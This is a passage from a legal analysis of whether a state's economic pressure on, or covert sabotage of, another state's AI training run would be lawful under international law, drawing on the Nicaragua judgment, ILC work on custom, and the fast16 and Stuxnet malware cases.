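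The last two factors could help A. The preamble gives international peace and security as an example of a recognised concern, so A's case would be stronger if it had evidence of danger and had offered B talks or inspections before cutting off chips. But the factor about recognised concerns also helps the EU, since peace and human rights are among the usual reasons for its own sanctions.

The regulation covers some pressure that is lawful. The EU may suspend its obligations towards the other country only if the coercion is an internationally wrongful act, as the law of countermeasures requires. Otherwise its response must comply with those obligations. The European Commission's examination can take four months and the governments' decision another ten weeks, so a 90-day training run could easily finish before the EU had decided whether the pressure was coercion.

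### Four ways to draw the line

Under the EU's threshold, the severity of the pressure matters. The International Law Commission used a similar idea for the related question of when one state is responsible for coercing another into a wrongful act. It required pressure that leaves the target no effective choice, and accepted that serious economic pressure might qualify. The best objection comes from the Nicaragua case, because if a total embargo by the United States against a much smaller neighbour was not severe enough, it is hard to say what would be.

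Another approach is to ask whether the state applying the pressure is demanding something. The EU's definition requires that the measure aim to obtain or prevent a particular act, and the Dutch government describes coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. This separates extortion from an ordinary decision to stop trading. However, A could avoid the rule by not saying what it wants. It would be strange for the law to reward that silence, since B would suffer the same ban and have no way to end it.

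Milanovic would put more weight on whether the target is free to decide the matter. He warns against excluding economic measures from the definition of coercion just because some sanctions seem justified. In his view, pressure to make a state comply with an existing legal obligation generally cannot be prohibited intervention, although it may break other rules. But the state applying the pressure makes the first judgment about what the target owes, so powerful states could use doubtful obligations to justify pressuring weaker states.

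Governments that regularly impose sanctions are closest to a fourth view, that a measure lawful on its own does not become unlawful because of its purpose. If a state may refuse to sell chips for no reason, it seems odd that it may not refuse for a reason. But domestic law often makes it a crime to demand money for keeping a secret, even when the person was free to reveal the secret and free to ask for money. And if only unlawful means count as coercion, the ban on intervention adds little, because the target could already complain about the means.

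A court following the Nicaragua judgment would in any case require interference with a choice that a state is entitled to make freely. The main dispute is over which kinds of pressure on that choice count as coercion.

### From refusing chips to threatening sabotage

Suppose A escalates its pressure on B in five steps, no treaty protects their trade, and B has no legal duty to stop the laboratory's run. The table shows the result if a court relied mainly on one test.

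| A's measure | Severity | Link to a demand | Free choice | Lawful means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell chips | Probably lawful | Lawful | Lawful, since A asks for nothing | Lawful |
| Refuses until training stops | Probably lawful | Intervention | Intervention | Lawful |
| Forces other countries to refuse as well | Depends on whether B has other suppliers | Intervention | Intervention | Lawful if A only withdraws its own trade |
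| Threatens to cut off cloud services under contract | Intervention if essential services depend on them | Intervention | Intervention | Lawful unless a treaty protects the services |
| Threatens sabotage | Unclear; the harm may be modest | Intervention | Intervention | Intervention if the sabotage would be unlawful |

A plain refusal to sell is not generally seen as unlawful intervention. The American chip rules, as written, are mostly plain refusals, because they set no condition that Beijing could meet to have them lifted. B could argue that if A makes nearly all the world's advanced chips, a refusal denies B control over its decisions about AI, but this stretches the idea of losing control too far, since B never controlled A's chips. Sabotage is different because it interferes with computers the laboratory is already using.

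The tests start to give different results when A offers to resume sales once the training stops. The harm to B is no greater than before, and B now has a way to end it, but A has made a demand about B's AI policy. The Nicaragua judgment favours A. Under the EU's approach, B would have to show that the pressure was serious, which would be hard while the laboratory still has its 60,000 chips. To count as intervention, the pressure must also be directed at B's government. If A only tells the laboratory that it will not supply companies training such models, this is closer to an ordinary condition of sale.

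Suppose State D also makes advanced chips, and A threatens to close its market to D's goods unless D stops supplying B. D may have a better complaint than B, because D's choice of trading partners is part of its foreign policy and no dangerous training is happening in D. Milanovic takes a similar view of American pressure on other countries to keep equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. He has no doubt that the pressure interfered with their free choices, but he finds it much harder to say whether it was coercive. A may try to persuade D by sharing its experts' findings, since persuasion without a threat is not coercion.

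Cutting off cloud services is a more serious threat if B's hospitals and ministries run on servers owned by A's companies, because B could not replace those services in a week. The WTO's agreement on services has a security exception like the one for goods, so A might still argue that its means are lawful. The Nicaragua judgment is least convincing as a precedent here, because losing a sugar market does not stop a country from treating its patients. The EU would count a credible threat as coercion even if A never carried it out.

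A threat of sabotage is the only step at which even a test of lawful means favours B, at least if the sabotage itself would break a rule. A test of severity might favour A at this step. The silent corruption would cost the laboratory $86.4 million. If a chip ban kept it from renting another 60,000 chips for a year, it would lose computing time worth about $1.05 billion, roughly 12 times as much. By that measure alone, refusing to sell chips would be worse than threatening to break into a data centre. Severity is therefore a poor test on its own, though it may still help to distinguish a cloud shutdown from a minor trade restriction.

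The kind of pressure also affects whether a treaty that B signs is valid. Under the law of treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, but no equivalent rule covers economic pressure. If B signed a treaty pausing its AI project, it could escape the treaty if A had obtained it by threatening to bomb the data centre, but not on the ground that A had cut off its chips. A threat of silent corruption probably falls short of force, so a treaty obtained that way might well stand.

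### Whether B is free to endanger other states

A would have difficulty arguing that a project which might kill people everywhere is not B's own business, because the ICJ rejected a similar argument about weapons. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and saw it as proof of aggressive intent. The court replied that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. On that reasoning, B may build an army that frightens its neighbours, and it is hard to see why it may not also allow a company to train a model.

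A could answer that a government controls its army, whereas the danger here is partly that nobody will control the model. That makes the laboratory more like a factory whose fumes might cross the border, which a state is not free to ignore. The distinction is fair, but the argument then depends on the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which may not cover AI and mostly requires a state to take care.

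Even if the duty covers AI, B would still have some free choice over the subject. Milanovic points out that international law now regulates almost everything to some extent, so a matter remains a state's own if the law leaves it any discretion. B might have to assess the risk but still be free to decide whether the training goes ahead.

The wording of A's demand therefore matters. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its partners imposed severe economic and travel restrictions on Qatar and gave it 13 demands. Milanovic thinks most of the demands concerned matters that Qatar could decide freely, such as whether to close the broadcaster Al Jazeera or a Turkish military base. Others, such as ending alleged support for terrorist organisations, might have required only what Qatar was already legally obliged to do. On this reasoning, if B has a duty of care, A could press it to assess the laboratory's run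 and consult the states at risk. A demand to stop the run would be justified only if the danger were so clear that no careful government would let it continue, and a demand to hand over the model would not be justified.

B's public promises about AI safety are unlikely to help A much. The United States also accused Nicaragua of breaking a 1979 pledge to hold free elections. The ICJ found that the pledge was political, and added that even a binding pledge would have been owed to the Organization of American States, so the United States could not insist on it.

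A's motives will also attract suspicion. Wu, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, argues for closer scrutiny of states that interfere for supposedly benevolent reasons, because those reasons can hide self-interest. B could easily accuse A of this, since A has a competing project.

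## What silence and denial do to the defence and to custom

Suppose State A has corrupted the laboratory's run, and State B's investigators have found traces that point to A's intelligence service. A can admit the operation and argue that the law excused it, deny everything, or decline to comment. Denial is often the sensible diplomatic choice, but an excuse explains why a state acted, and A cannot give that explanation while denying that it acted.

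### Why a denial suspends the defence

B or C would first have to prove that A carried out the operation and that the operation broke a rule. If they did, A would have to raise necessity or countermeasures itself and prove every condition. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility puts the burden of proof on the state that relies on an excuse, partly because that state is often the only one that fully knows the facts.

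In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered an excuse that nobody had pleaded. The United States had defended its support for the rebels as collective self-defence. The Court rejected that argument, then considered whether the same conduct might be a lawful countermeasure and decided that it was not. Nicaragua's alleged interference could have justified proportionate countermeasures by its victims, but not by a third state such as the United States, and least of all an intervention involving force. But the United States had admitted supporting the rebels and explained why. If A denied everything, a court would have neither an admission nor A's account of the danger.

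A could try arguing in the alternative that it did not corrupt the run, but that whoever did was justified. Nothing in the ILC Articles forbids this, though A would struggle to prove the justification. It could use published research to show that the model was dangerous. But a plea of necessity depends mostly on what A's experts had told ministers, why ministers thought C would not help, and how A's operators had protected the other customers. A could not present those facts without conceding that its ministers and operators were involved.

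If A denies the sabotage, it can still withdraw the denial later and plead necessity. Refusing to comment leaves A better placed than lying, because A then has no false statement to retract when it asks a court to trust its account of a secret decision.

### Pleading an excuse after years of denial

Article 25 sets no deadline for pleading necessity, so A could still raise the defence if a leak exposed the operation 15 years later. A court would judge the peril on the evidence reasonably available when A acted. This could help A if the model turned out to be harmless, but could hurt A if the model proved dangerous for reasons nobody knew at the time.

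Countermeasures are harder to plead late, because A had to call on B to stop its hacking before taking them. If A protested about the hacking of the tax ministry and later told B privately that countermeasures had begun, it may still be able to use the defence after years of public silence. If A did neither, it cannot fix that afterwards.

The Nicaragua judgment shows how sceptically a court may treat a justification raised late. The American activities began in 1981, but El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or say that it had asked for American help, until August 1984. The United States also never sent the Security Council the report that the UN Charter requires from a state acting in self-defence. The court treated the missing report as evidence that the United States had not really believed it was acting in self-defence, especially since the United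 States had made the same argument against another state. It did not treat the omission as a breach, because it was applying customary law, which has no reporting duty. The court also noted that the American measures started months after the Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had failed.

No rule requires a state to report an act of necessity. Still, a court could ask why a government that thought human survival was at stake had warned nobody. If A's ministers told their parliament in the month of the sabotage that the risks of AI were under control, B's lawyers would quote those statements against A.

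A's best protection is a file that it put together before and during the operation. It would need to contain:

- all the experts' assessments, including those that put the risk at 1%
- A's requests to B and C and their replies, or the reasons for not asking
- the lawful alternatives that ministers considered, and why they rejected them
- the limits on the operation, and what would have made A end it
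- what A did when it learned of harm to anyone else

A file that contained only the 20% estimates would look as if somebody had written it for a future judge. A would also have to be willing to release the file. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. That precedent would not help A much, because A has to prove necessity, and any document it withholds is evidence missing from its case.

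Delay can also increase what A owes if it loses. If a court added simple interest at 5% a year to the laboratory's $86.4 million loss, A would owe $172.8 million after 20 years. B could lose its claim if it knew about the sabotage and let the matter drop, but hardly by failing to complain before it knew.

### Why secret practice makes no law

States also make customary law through what they do and what they say about it, so A's choice matters beyond its own dispute. If states regularly sabotaged one another's AI projects, it might seem that the law would eventually permit such sabotage.

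In paragraph 186 of the Nicaragua judgment, the court explained why a rule can survive frequent breaches. States' conduct had to be generally, not perfectly, consistent with the bans on force and intervention, and states had to generally treat departures as breaches. A state that defends an apparent breach by appealing to an exception within the rule strengthens the rule, even if the exception does not apply.

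That passage concerns states that offer an excuse. The International Law Commission went a little further in its 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, saying that breaches do not necessarily prevent a general practice from existing, particularly when the state concerned denies the violation or expresses support for the rule.

However, A's denial is only weak evidence that A thinks sabotage is unlawful. A state may deny a lawful act because it is embarrassing or because admitting it would expose an agent. Governments routinely deny spying, and few lawyers infer from this that customary law forbids espionage as such. But if A wanted the law to change, it would need evidence that it thinks sabotage is lawful, and a denial doesn't provide any.

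Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. The International Law Commission says that other states must know of a practice before it can contribute to custom, although it need not be public. The corruption therefore adds nothing to custom while it stays secret. Once exposed, it can count as practice, but the Commission also requires the state to have acted out of a belief in its legal right or obligation, rather than political expediency. A legal opinion kept secret in A's defence ministry cannot show other states that A had such a belief, though a published one might if A had followed the advice.

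What A says after exposure therefore affects its defence and the law in different ways.

| A's public position | Effect on A's defence | Effect on custom |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not do it" | A cannot realistically prove an excuse while the denial stands | No support for a right to sabotage |
| No comment | An excuse remains possible, but evidence may be lost | Very little |
| "We did it out of necessity" | A must prove every condition | Supports the rule that A says it had to break |
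| "We did it, and no rule forbids it" | A needs no excuse if it is right | Supports a right to sabotage, if other states accept the claim |

Only the last position could move the law towards permitting sabotage, and a state that wants to keep its operation covert cannot take it. *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (2015), by the American lawyer Alexandra Perina, examines this problem in covert action that is widely known but that no government will acknowledge. Perina was concerned that such action impedes the development of law, because the acting state gives no legal reasons and other states have no legal claim to answer.

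A cannot exempt itself from a new rule by acting in secret either. A state that objects to a rule while it is forming can stay outside it, but the International Law Commission requires the objection to be clear, persistent and known to other states. If the strict view of sovereignty became customary law, Britain could point to years of public statements against it, but a state that had only broken into foreign data centres in secret would have no such record.

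### fast16 and the corrupted calculations

The closest known precedent for corrupting a training run became public only in April 2026, when the American security company SentinelOne published *fast16* (2026), an analysis of sabotage software whose core components date from 2005. The software altered the results of high-precision scientific and engineering calculations. It could also spread within a facility, so somebody who repeated a calculation on another computer might get the same wrong answer.

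The researchers had not identified all of the software's intended targets. *Fast16*, published the following month by another security company, Symantec, confirmed that the software tampered with two commercial simulation programs. The software did so only when they were modelling high-explosive detonations, under conditions that match the design of a nuclear weapon.

The evidence about who made fast16 is circumstantial. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including instructions for NSA operators on how to treat other software they might find on a computer. The instruction for fast16 was to carry on, which suggests that it belonged to the United States or a friendly state. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that the United States, Israel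 or another ally probably created it, while Symantec does not name a state.

Zetter also quotes David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright thinks the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, though he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

The software's effect is even less certain. Zero Day describes engineers seeing results that made successful simulations look like failures. Symantec leaves open whether the results showed false failures, false successes or just anomalies. It found that the software supported up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and that support for an older version was apparently added after support for a newer one. Symantec takes this order as a possible sign that the engineers noticed something wrong and went back to the older version. SentinelOne thought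 corrupted calculations might contribute to catastrophic damage, but Albright doubts the bad figures ever reached real equipment. He expects they mainly wasted time and money and damaged morale.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April, found a state origin plausible but had no solid evidence about the target. It guessed that the software made a material look stronger than it was. Symantec's later work largely settles which programs the software targeted, but there is still no public evidence of how much delay it caused.

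Even so, the case closely resembles the silent corruption. In both, the computers keep running, the owner pays for work that is worth little, and the engineers probably look for the fault in their own methods. But Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so if it was designing a weapon, the saboteur could at least have accused it of breaking an obligation. A has no comparable treaty to cite against B.

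fast16 has almost no value as a precedent for a legal right to sabotage. Other states could not have accepted a practice they did not know about, and Iran's failure to protest for more than 20 years does not show acceptance if it never found the software. Iran has had a reason to react for only a few months, since May 2026, in a year when it has also been at war. To complain, it would more or less have to admit that somebody in Iran was simulating nuclear explosions.

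The discovery should also worry A, because investigators who cannot work out what an operation did today may easily do so in ten years. Somebody uploaded a sample of fast16 to a public malware database in 2017, where it attracted almost no attention. According to Zero Day, a SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it.

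### Stuxnet and a label nobody used

Stuxnet, which gradually damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing their operators normal readings, has been public for much longer. Zero Day reports that the United States and Israel created it, that President George W. Bush authorised the operation after a successful test in 2006, and that a Dutch agent installed it in autumn 2007. The aim was to slow enrichment and gain time to bring Iran back to negotiations, which is much like A's best argument for delaying the laboratory until inspectors arrive. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation or offered that argument as a legal defence.

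Stuxnet went undetected for about three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Iranian officials have condemned the attack, but no state had called it a use of force when Corn and Jensen wrote their Lieber Institute summary in 2024.

Iran's failure to call Stuxnet a use of force is better evidence than the silence over fast16, because Iran knew about the damage and had plenty of time to respond. But it does not mean that Iran thought the operation was lawful. Stuxnet could also have violated Iran's sovereignty or the ban on intervention, and a government can condemn an attack without choosing between these rules. Iran also had a reason to avoid a legal argument about Natanz, since the Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to stop enriching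 uranium.

### What other states' silence might mean

The International Law Commission accepts that a failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that states regard it as lawful, but only under two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, for instance because the practice harmed the silent state's interests or rights. The state must also have been in a position to react, meaning it knew about the practice and had enough time and ability to respond. Even then, the state may have been silent for another reason.

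States' silence about Stuxnet does not clearly show that they tolerate sabotage below the level of armed attack. That is the reading most favourable to A, and it has some force because states have known about Stuxnet since 2010, and at least some would probably have said which rule it broke if they thought it plainly unlawful. But most states were not its target, so the circumstances did not clearly call for them to react. It is also unclear what they would have been accepting. The Commission looks for acceptance both by the states that engage in a practice and by those in a position to respond, and the states presumed responsible for Stuxnet never claimed a right to do it.

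Victims may also stay silent because they cannot tell who attacked them. This explains much of the silence in the first weeks after an incident. A government that knows its centrifuges or training runs are failing, but not that another state is responsible, does not yet know of any state practice. It explains less once intelligence agencies and security companies have investigated. A victim can also condemn an operation without naming the attacker, by saying that any state that carried it out violated its sovereignty.

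Governments may also stay silent because they want to keep the same option for themselves. A government that expects to break into foreign networks has a reason to prefer legal uncertainty. Efrony and Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf* (2018) gives this reading some support. It examines eleven cases involving cyber operations, all from after the first Tallinn Manual came out in 2013, and finds that states' interest in legal certainty was uneven and that it was unclear whether they were ready to accept the manual's rules.

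This last explanation, that states want to keep their options open, probably accounts for much of the silence among those with strong cyber forces. It does not help A, because the International Law Commission does not count silence kept for convenience as acceptance of a legal rule. Such silence does not strengthen a ban either, so it mostly leaves the law as uncertain as it was.

A state's motives for staying silent can be mixed. *Quantum of Silence* (2019), by Dustin Lewis, Naz Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum, studied states' reactions to claims of self-defence and urged caution about treating silence as agreement. That caution applies even more strongly to covert sabotage, because a state that claims self-defence at least tells others what it has done and why.

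### Why B might keep the secret too

B may have as much reason as A to say nothing. If it announced that A had corrupted the run, it would reveal that the laboratory's security had failed and confirm to A that the operation had worked. It might also have to disclose how its investigators traced the intrusion. Its public might demand retaliation that the government did not want. If B was planning a similar operation against A, it would not want to call the method unlawful.

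The laboratory might hide the discovery from B's government, because its investors may forgive a software bug more readily than a foreign intruder who spent 30 days in its systems. The government could not then protest. The laboratory's own silence would not count directly, because the International Law Commission treats only the conduct of states, and sometimes of international organisations, as practice that forms custom.

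Publicity can also add to the damage. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment after the discovery of Stuxnet. If B announced the sabotage, other laboratories in B might stop work to check their own runs, which would delay them further without A doing anything more.

If both governments stay quiet, they may avoid a crisis that neither wants. But if A was wrong about the danger, nobody will correct its mistake, and A may repeat it. The laboratory will not recover its $86.4 million. C may never learn that A broke into a building on its territory, and until it does, nobody can treat C's silence as consent.

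B can protect its legal position without going public by sending A a confidential protest that reserves its rights. A would then find it hard to argue later that B had accepted the sabotage or abandoned its claim. The protest would also be evidence of B's view of the law, although only states that knew about it could take it into account.

### What public legal positions add

B could also publish its view of the law without mentioning the incident. The International Law Commission regards a state's express public statement that custom permits or forbids a practice as the clearest evidence of what it believes. If B announced that secretly altering the data or computations of a foreign AI project violates sovereignty, its silence about one corrupted run would no longer suggest that it tolerated such operations.

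Efrony and Shany thought that states might come to favour the manual's rules more as their need to coordinate responses to cyberattacks grew. Several governments have since endorsed parts of the manual, but governments that blame another state for a particular attack often do not say which rule that state broke.

Statements alone are not enough to prove a customary rule. In the Nicaragua case, both sides largely agreed about the law on force and intervention, but the International Court of Justice still checked whether state practice confirmed it. The International Law Commission counts some statements, such as diplomatic protests, as practice, but it requires separate proof of practice and legal belief. General papers would therefore carry more weight if governments also applied them to real operations, including those of friendly states.

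If the sabotage were exposed after A had publicly called such intrusions unlawful, B would quote A's statement, and A would have to rely on an excuse. A could not easily escape its stated position by pointing to its secret conduct. Where a state's words and actions conflict, the International Law Commission would assess them together and might give that state's practice less weight. That would reduce A's influence on the rule, but A would still be bound by it.
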